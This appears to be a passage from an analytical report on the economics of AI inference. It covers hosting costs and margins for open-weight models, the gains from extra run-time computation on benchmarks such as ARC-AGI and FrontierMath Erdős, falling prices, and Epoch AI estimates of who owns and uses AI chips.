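Independent hosts seem to cover their costs on popular open models. Patel and colleagues estimated the margins of Crusoe, a cloud company that sold access to DeepSeek-R1 at $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. If Crusoe used reasonably modern chips and current techniques, its costs were at most about $0.23 for input and $2.96 for output, leaving gross margins of up to 83% and 45%. The estimate assumes that the machines are always busy, which overstates any host's margins, but it also leaves out the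 savings from cached prompts, which understates Crusoe's.

These techniques are available to anyone because the main serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, are free. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced that SGLang could run it the same day. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) confirmed that both programs worked on Nvidia chips from release. Nvidia's program, TensorRT-LLM, did not support the larger V4 model properly, and for more than a week it could produce garbage output without crashing.

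A model that works on the first day may not yet run efficiently. On one kind of Nvidia server, better software alone raised V4's output per unit of electricity by about 1.7 times in six weeks. On AMD's MI355X chip, V4 at first produced one or two tokens a second per user, and AMD's engineers improved its throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. A host that can tune its own software gets these gains earlier, but most of the gains later reach everyone through the free programs.

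### What still favours the largest hosts

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its serving system in early 2025. The Decoder reported that over 24 hours, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. They ran on an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this cost $87,072, or about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input.

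On those figures, running a worldwide service took about 1,800 chips and $32 million a year. DeepSeek also calculated a theoretical profit of 545%. The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* puts the revenue behind that figure at $562,027 a day, which assumes every token was billed at R1's price. ThePrint's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* reported that actual revenue was "substantially lower" because V3 was cheaper and only some of DeepSeek's services charged users. The cost figures are more useful than the profit figure, although they too depend on an assumed rent.

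Outsiders soon came close to DeepSeek's performance. In May 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* described running the model with SGLang on 96 H100 chips in a commercial cloud. Each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens or generated 22,300 output tokens a second, compared with DeepSeek's averages of 73,700 and 14,800. The comparison is loose because LMSYS tested uniform prompts on a less restricted chip, while DeepSeek was serving live traffic. Still, the 12 rented servers each handled token volumes in the same range as the servers in DeepSeek's own fleet of more than 200.

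Newer systems are cheaper to run. In June 2026, Shan and colleagues calculated a cost of 15.6 cents per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB300 racks, at 50 tokens a second per user. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as V3. Their figure comes from a benchmark at full load, while the 2025 figure comes from a working service, so the real saving is probably smaller than the threefold difference between them.

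DeepSeek's fleet peaked at 278 servers, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved the spare machines to research and training. Without that other work, paying for 278 servers all day would have raised its costs by about 23%. A host that only sells tokens has to find night-time customers, rent by the hour or absorb the cost. The penalty grows quickly for small hosts with uneven traffic. A host whose machines are busy a third of the time pays three times as much per token as one whose machines are always busy.

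DeepSeek served 56.3% of its input tokens from cache, and agents can reuse far more. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed 393 recorded coding sessions on various machines. Half the requests to DeepSeek V4 had prompts longer than 88,000 tokens, but half the answers were shorter than about 400. When one server with eight B300 chips served 384 agents at once, 92% of the prompt text came from cache.

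A single server was therefore enough to reach a cache hit rate that only 11 of 54 hosts on OpenRouter had matched by September. An agent mostly reuses its own conversation, so a host can benefit without millions of customers, provided it has enough memory as well as software that sends each conversation back to the chips that hold its history. In one test with MiniMax's M3 model, only 29% of the text was found in cache with poor routing, when 96% was possible.

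Caching makes large batches more valuable. Reusing 95% of every prompt would remove most of the arithmetic in Epoch AI's formula, leaving memory traffic as the bottleneck well beyond 869 users. With 5,000 users, the rack would produce more than twice as many tokens per second as with 869. Memory capacity eventually limits the batch size, because the chips have to hold every user's cache.

Many large services run prefill and decode on separate machines so that a long prompt doesn't interrupt other users' answers. The host can then choose the right number of machines for each stage. The minimum number of chips this requires is modest. One of the best arrangements that Quilici and colleagues tested for DeepSeek V4 used 40 chips, a little over half a rack.

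The rack matters more because its chips exchange data 7 to 10 times faster than chips in separate servers, so a host can spread one copy of a mixture-of-experts model over all of them. Each chip then holds fewer experts and runs each one for more users at every step. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in a GB200 rack produced nearly three times as much output as a chip of the same generation in an eight-chip server.

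In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, a GB300 rack had almost no advantage over an eight-chip B300 server when running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 130 tokens a second. At 200, the server was cheaper, at $1.41 per million tokens compared with $2.10 on the rack. The smaller MiniMax M3 was cheaper on ordinary servers even for long agent sessions. So a host without racks can still compete on fast service and medium-sized models, but it pays more to serve the largest models in bulk.

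Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's newest racks produced 10 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. The gap exists partly because engineers spend less time on software for older chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that the H100's generation struggles with Kimi K3 mainly because nobody has written the software it needs. A host stuck with old chips because of export controls or a long lease is at a much bigger disadvantage than a small host with new ones.

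The largest companies pay less for the same hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* estimates that one AMD chip costs a hyperscaler $1.50 an hour, a neocloud $2.09 and a retail customer $2.10. At those rates, a million Kimi K3 tokens, counting input and output, cost the hyperscaler 26 cents and the other two 36 cents.

Very large buyers can get even better terms. AMD has given OpenAI and Meta options on its own shares, which small hosts can't get. SemiAnalysis estimates that the options would be worth slightly more than the price of the chips if AMD's share price reached $600 and the two firms bought enough chips, though the shares may not reach that price.

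Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia sells its chips for about four times what they cost to make, so a company that designs its own can avoid much of that markup, though it has to pay for the design work. They had not yet benchmarked Google's or Amazon's chips, so the size of the saving is unknown. It could be the largest cost advantage of all, and the companies that have it rent out chips as well as serving models.

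Custom hardware can also be a burden. Some firms buy chips that only generate tokens very fast for a few users. SemiAnalysis points out that these firms have to guess how many customers will want that speed, while owners of ordinary GPUs can use software to change the mix of speeds they offer from hour to hour.

The measured advantages are mostly modest. A neocloud's costs are about 40% higher than a hyperscaler's because the hyperscaler has cheaper chips, and DeepSeek's night-time work was worth about 23%. Together, these advantages would leave a well-run independent host paying about 1.7 times as much per token as the best-placed large provider. That would be a serious handicap in a price war, but it is far smaller than the ninefold gap that Ord's formula gave small firms when pre-training made up most of the cost. It fits his prediction that small firms could charge nearly as little as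 large ones, but only for firms that can fill their machines.

### Running a model on one's own machines

A company or person that runs a model alone gives up most of the savings from sharing. They first need enough memory to hold the weights, plus some room for the cache. At 4 bits per weight, every billion weights take half a gigabyte.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
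| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 16 GB |
| Qwen3.5 (largest tested) | 397 billion | About 200 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | About 370 GB |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB |

Only the first fits on a home graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Most of the others need a server with several data-centre chips, and Quilici and colleagues note that Kimi K3 is too big even for a server with eight B200 chips.

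A company's cost per token depends on how busy it keeps its server. The Lenovo estimate for an eight-chip machine is 38 cents a minute, or about $23 an hour. Shan and colleagues' measurements imply that eight B200 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro produce roughly 8,700 tokens a second when each user receives 50 tokens a second. At full load, the company would pay about 73 cents per million tokens. If the server ran at full load for only 40 hours a week and sat idle otherwise, the company would pay about $3 per million. It could reduce this by running jobs overnight, as DeepSeek did.

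Many companies will find it cheaper to use a hosting provider than to run their own server. Those that run their own anyway pay extra to keep their data on site and to use a model that no supplier can withdraw or change.

A person running a model at home pays more per token but uses very few tokens. Suppose a graphics card draws 600 watts and generates 50 tokens a second from a 32-billion-weight model. A million tokens would take five and a half hours and use about 50 cents of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity alone would cost three times the full cost that Shan and colleagues calculated for a model 50 times larger on GB300 racks. But one long reasoning answer of 8,700 tokens would take about three minutes and use less than half a cent of electricity, too little to change most people's habits.

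Mixture-of-experts models can also run on a single user's machine if it has a lot of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis calculates that GLM-5, which also has 744 billion weights, reads only about 21 gigabytes per token when it serves one user. A workstation that holds the whole model and reads 400 gigabytes a second could therefore generate at most 19 tokens a second. At that speed, the same reasoning answer would take nearly eight minutes. Long prompts would be a bigger problem, because processing them depends on fast arithmetic, which such machines lack. The machines are therefore poorly suited to coding agents, whose prompts run to tens of thousands of tokens.

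Home users mostly run small models, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best of these were a year or less behind the frontier. The largest open-weight models have become harder to run at home. They grew from 671 billion weights (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024) to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3, summer 2026), while the memory of a home graphics card stayed at about 32 gigabytes.

The 2025 estimate is therefore an unreliable guide to late 2026. Open-weight models lag by four months on average, so if the lag at home is still about a year, a home user waits roughly eight months longer than a host's customers for the same capability. The wait may be longer for work that needs long prompts or the broad knowledge that small distilled models lack, and shorter for a narrow skill such as solving maths problems.

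## Benchmark experiments on what extra run-time computation buys

People who can afford more tokens gain an advantage only if the extra tokens produce better answers. Researchers can test this by keeping a model's weights fixed, changing the budget and recording the score. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, describes two ways to compare the results. Evaluators can compare scores at one budget, often the one where scores level off, though some never level off. They can also choose a score and compare the minimum spending needed to reach it, but this gives no figure for a model that can't reach it.

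### The first results

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 with a chart of its accuracy on AIME, a hard maths competition for American school students, against the computation it used during the test. Accuracy rose in roughly a straight line, but the computation axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by about the same factor. The axis had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't work out how much computation the gains required.

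That December, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks and competitions, tested an early version of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that people find fairly easy. On a small budget, o3 scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its errors. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the large budget at about $3,000 a puzzle, so the small one was probably about $20.

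Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. That beat the score from o3's expensive run 14 months earlier, at about 1/5,800 of the price. This price drop is an extreme case. ARC-AGI-1 was a famous target, and developers had plenty of time to train models on similar puzzles, so the price of general ability has probably fallen more slowly.

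### Why the gains level off

The simplest way to use more computation on a problem is to let the model try it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the chance of solving the problem in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this to three invented problems.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
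|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average of the three | 4% | 25% | 58% | 88% |

For any one problem, extra attempts do little at first, then help a lot, then stop mattering. A benchmark contains problems of many difficulties, so the average score rises fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in budget, much like the line on OpenAI's chart. It levels off when the model has almost no chance of solving the remaining problems.

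Repeated attempts help less when nobody can check the answers. A vote among the attempts can still select an answer, but if the model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts only make the vote more likely to select it.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes parallel scaling, in which a model makes several separate attempts, from sequential scaling, in which it extends a single chain of reasoning. Some methods combine the two by branching from a promising step. The theory treats reasoning as a partly random walk through a network of skills that the model learned in training. Its equations reproduce the straight-line relationship between performance and the logarithm of computation, and they imply that the best way to spend a computing budget depends on how hard the task is for that particular model. They also allow for reasoning to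 make progress on tasks where larger models had stopped improving. The theory mostly explains patterns that other researchers had already measured, so it is less able to predict where a new model's performance curve will flatten.

Working for Epoch AI in 2023, before reasoning models existed, Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques for replacing training computation with extra inference. They found that most could make up for about a tenfold cut in training before their benefits ran out. Repeated attempts could replace much more when answers were easy to check, as in some programming tasks. These findings agree with Ord's rule of thumb.

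Later tests of single models also found real but limited gains. In 2025, researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 research-level maths problems from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The model solved six problems in each run, though not all the same ones, and eight across both. The second run therefore raised the number of problems solved by a third.

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI varied the token budget on its simulated hacking networks, including the 32-step one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Better models made a bigger difference. At 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

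### What $300 buys on an unsolved problem

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and 652 of those in Thomas Bloom's catalogue were still open in August 2026. Many are obscure and turn out to be easy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark in September, for which Bloom chose the 68 problems he considered the most interesting and difficult.

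A model solves a problem by proving or disproving it in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It works without human help or internet access, using a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. An attempt ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of working time.

Five models each attempted every problem once. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. All five had the same software and nominal budget, so the weights are the most likely explanation for Astra's two solutions.

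Astra's budget was actually larger than $300. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testers used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's failed attempts had cost $545 to $572. They corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's true prices. This excluded its $405 disproof of problem 1, a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem.

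Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the software. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five problems.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, each time for less than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six disproofs of problem 74 use three different arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also use three. The ability to solve both problems was evidently in the weights, and $300 of run-time computation was enough to elicit it.

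Spending more helped on the other three. Every solution cost more than $300, and Astra failed at each of the three at least once, so a customer needed a larger budget, several attempts or both.

Spending more produced no solutions to the other 63 problems. Astra completed 172 attempts on 56 of them, two to five on each. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, as seems to have been the case on problems 548 and 571, three attempts per problem would have solved about 70% of them. Astra's chances on most of these problems must therefore be far lower. It might still solve a few with a much larger budget, but nobody has measured how much larger the budget would need to be.

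All the attempts together cost over $220,000, of which the successful ones account for about $4,600, or 2%. A successful attempt costs a few hundred dollars, but nobody can know in advance which problems Astra will solve. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, based on a 3% success rate at $300 an attempt. The three additional solutions cost roughly $67,000 each if the benchmark run accounts for $20,000 of the total. This estimate is crude because the extra attempts followed no fixed plan and the testers didn't try every problem equally often.

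The test may understate what the models can do, since they have to write their proofs in Lean as well as find them. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. Some of the money spent in the Erdős test went on this kind of translation.

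The zeros for the other four models also need some caution, because each model tried each problem only once, and a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem will usually fail a single attempt. But the four models failed all 272 of their attempts, while Astra once solved problem 74 for $47. At least on that problem, having better weights mattered more than spending six times as much.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs, which the company attributes to a model it hasn't released. Epoch AI noted in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they obtained their best mathematical results. Unless OpenAI publishes what each proof cost, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better weights and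 how much from a bigger budget. Ord worries about this kind of private spending.

### The software around a model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the task. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles that o3 attempted, gives a model simple games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses.

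The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's model. The model keeps its own notes throughout the game but loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI features that preserve Astra's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
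|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Changing the harness raised the score more than any reasoning setting did. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it also saved money with the Provider Adapter by using 49% fewer tokens, and it finished about 3.7 times faster.

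In both harnesses, the run with the most reasoning cost the least and the run with none cost the most, the opposite of what the theory of richer users would suggest. This is probably because a model that thinks harder about each move needs fewer moves, and every extra move means sending the game's history through the model again. A customer who set the effort to low to save money would have paid more for a worse result.

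Comparisons between models can be very misleading if they ignore the harness. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's weights account for about 55 points of the 92-point gap, and OpenAI's software accounts for the other 37.

Control over the harness can therefore amount to control over capability. Only OpenAI can read Astra's reasoning state, so customers can reuse it only through features OpenAI chooses to offer. A host running an open-weight model has all of the model's reasoning on its own machines, so with good engineers it can build an equivalent feature.

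People outside the AI companies also build good harnesses. Scientific American describes one from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that runs a ChatGPT model and lets it consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it gets stuck. It scored best of the AI systems compared on ten maths problems, solving six or seven. But consulting so many models is expensive, and some wrong answers cost almost $1,000. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid worries that researchers will need to include large token budgets in their grant applications.

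### What the same result costs later

The median list price per million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Prices still range from one cent per million input tokens for the cheapest models to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro. The median is also a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task, because newer models often use many more tokens.

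Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens a model used by the lowest price any host was charging. They then tracked the cost of reaching a given score from April 2024 to November 2025. It fell five- to tenfold a year on graduate-level science questions and competition maths. It seemed to fall at a similar rate for programming, but they had only 21 data points for that.

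They attribute about a threefold annual fall in cost to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Costs also fell much faster for the most demanding results. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band.

Over the same period, running the newest models on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends can hold at once. If this year's best score costs $1,000, the same score might cost $100 to $200 next year, while next year's best costs $3,000 to $18,000.

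Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science questions improved at only about half the overall rate when cost was held fixed, so roughly half of the measured progress came with more expensive inference. The effect was much smaller for maths and programming, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly making the models more expensive to run.

Redwood Research's finding that cheap runs have kept pace with expensive ones doesn't conflict with this, because it comes mostly from software tasks. Redwood also cautions that models pass few long tasks, and probably mainly the ones that happen to be cheap, so the cost of the others is unknown.

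The cost of a result can fall even when the price per token rises. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to do the same that December. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell about threefold, so each token cost nearly three times as much. The saving came from the newer model's weights, which produce more concise reasoning.

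*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in token prices. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with an estimate of each model's capability based on 64 benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token at a given capability level fell by about 40% a year. The prices of individual models hardly moved, and the whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of the decline happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. There was no decline from January to July 2026.

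The size of that fall is quite uncertain. Six of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones show signs that developers may have trained on the questions. Zhu's estimate of the annual fall ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on whether it includes those benchmarks and how it treats measurement error. The figures also use list prices, so they miss discounts.

Zhu's index covers all the models on sale, including overpriced ones, while Gundlach and colleagues' estimates focus on the cheapest route to each score. Zhu's index also leaves out the savings when a newer model needs fewer tokens. Someone who wants a specific result and is willing to switch models should see prices fall closer to five- or tenfold a year, if the trend up to 2025 has continued.

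Whether completed tasks became cheaper across the whole market is still unknown. Zhu withdrew a result on cost per task from an earlier version of the paper because the data can't support it. Outsiders measured each model's token use per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. The estimates run from a 44% annual fall to a 120% annual rise, and all are compatible with no change. Zhu also cites a study by Emberson and Roodman for Epoch AI, which found that the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance has become about 13 times cheaper each year since 2023. Zhu's data can't confirm or refute that estimate because it covers only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

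### How long a capability stays expensive

These rates give a rough idea of how long people with less money have to wait. The table shows how long a result would take to become 10, 100 or 1,000 times cheaper.

| Annual fall in price | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu's token index) | 4.5 years | 9 years | 13.5 years |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
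| Tenfold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

If the price of a fixed result falls at least fivefold a year, a capability that costs ten times what ordinary users can afford will reach them within about a year and a half, and one that costs a hundred times what they can afford will take two to three years. At that rate, the expected cost of an Erdős solution would fall from $10,000 to $100 by 2029 or sooner. Solving the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles became affordable much faster than the table implies. Other capabilities could take far longer, especially if the flat prices in Zhu's data for 2026 are the start of a slowdown.

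How rich a user must be to benefit from extra computation depends on the task. Many professionals could afford $300 for one attempt at a problem that matters to them, but very few could spend $220,000 on attempts at 68 problems to find the handful that a model can solve. Money gives the biggest advantage to organizations that can pay for many attempts even when most fail, such as drug companies, governments and AI developers.

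As long as the newest capabilities keep getting more expensive, cheaper models don't remove this advantage, because richer users move on to the newest capabilities. The gap in useful ability may still shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* calculates that within a few years a model running on $1,000 a year would improve as fast as the most expensive ones. The Erdős results fit the paper's picture of diminishing returns, with an exception. The gain from the models that solved nothing to the one that solved two problems came from new weights, and no one could buy access to those until OpenAI decided to sell it.

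## Estimates of who owns and uses the chips

The chips used to run models for customers can also train new ones, and DeepSeek moved machines from one job to the other every night. Both the few firms that train frontier models and the many that run them therefore depend on chip owners. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the top of the ECI in September 2026, own almost none of the chips they use. Google owns the most chips but has signed a deal to rent more from a competitor.

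### Counting chips from the outside

Most public figures come from Epoch AI, which estimates separately how many chips companies have sold, who owns them and who uses them. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's number. The seventh version of Google's chip, the TPU, does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

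Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by working out how many the makers have sold, mostly from their revenue and estimated prices, and then allocating those chips to buyers. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of customers, but it has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share of that half, and Epoch AI checks their figures against what each company spends on equipment. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. It then raises these companies' chip counts by 3% to 6%, because they pay less per server than smaller clouds.

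The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Trainium, Amazon's own chip, where Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on indirect evidence and a few analysts.

Use is harder to estimate than ownership because developers rarely disclose which chips they have. OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so that much power could run 1.3 million H100s. The newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and does 2.5 times the work of an H100, so a fleet of GB200s on the same power would equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's fleet grew with the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling, and estimates that it equals 1.74 million H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending of $16.3 billion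 gives 1.64 million.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed its power capacity. The main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and a burst of growth late in the year might explain the difference. Amazon's sites for Anthropic probably held the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, so a total above a million across all of Anthropic's sites is plausible.

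For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts from the five million H100-equivalents that Google owns and assumes that 69% were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computation goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other, or 46% overall, which gives 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The result depends most on these two guesses. If DeepMind's share of Google's running chips were a third, it would have had about 1.1 million, fewer than Anthropic's median.

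### Owning and using

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that capacity, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its TPUs, which made up three-quarters of its fleet.

The table compares what companies owned at the end of 2025 with what their AI laboratories used, in millions of H100-equivalents. It leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, whose main role here is to rent chips to others.

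| Company | Owned | Used by its laboratory (median) | 90% range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 5.0 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |

Google owns by far the most chips, but OpenAI is estimated to use slightly more than DeepMind. That difference could easily be an error, since the ranges of the two estimates overlap almost completely. Meta owned more chips than OpenAI rented, but it needs perhaps half of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram.

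"Use" here means capacity available to a developer, and some of those chips may have been idle. Epoch AI counts the chips that other clouds use to serve Claude as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them, but it doesn't count the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models as OpenAI's. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April 2026, OpenAI no longer receives a share of Microsoft's revenue from serving those models.

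The median estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million sold were operating at the end of 2025, if installation took one quarter. The five would then have used about 38% of the world's working capacity. If installation took two quarters, only about 12 million were operating and their share would be close to half. The finding that they used under half is therefore probably right, but it may hold only narrowly.

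Other developers, independent hosts running open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and recommendations used the rest. The market for rented chips is therefore much wider than the market for frontier models, though large firms still lead it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of the $168 billion that customers spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), which reports figures from Synergy Research Group. That total covers all cloud computing, not just AI. Smaller specialists such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius are growing fast and taking market share from the leaders.

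Independent suppliers may offer smaller customers less choice than their number suggests. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. In early 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of CoreWeave's revenue.

### Research or customers

OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, which would put about 870,000 H100-equivalents on each side by the end of the year. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training.

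Estimates for Google are less consistent. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training and research at about 40% of Google's total capacity. If half of Google's capacity serves its cloud business, that would leave only a tenth for search, advertising, YouTube and consumer use of Gemini, which looks too little.

An even split between research and answering users gives a developer a reserve of chips when it runs short. OpenAI could have nearly doubled its capacity for answering users by stopping all research, although its next model would have suffered. A developer can also move chips from answering users to research, which a firm that only hosts other people's models can't do.

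Research also uses a growing amount of inference. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was roughly doubling every month. If this continues, a developer's own staff will compete with its customers for the same chips.

### How fast the leaders' share could grow

OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million two years later, or roughly fourfold a year. The world's total tripled in 2025. In its May 2026 essay, Epoch AI asks what would happen if that difference continued. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share after t years is

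share = 20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. About six months later the formula gives more than 100%, so the two rates can't both continue for that long.

Starting from a 15% share would delay the 80% mark by only about a year. The gap between the two growth rates matters far more, and newer data suggests that the world's total is growing more slowly than the essay assumed. In November, Epoch AI estimated 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic capacity between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

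| Leaders' growth per year | World growth per year | Time for their share to double | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |
| 3× | 3× | Never | Never |

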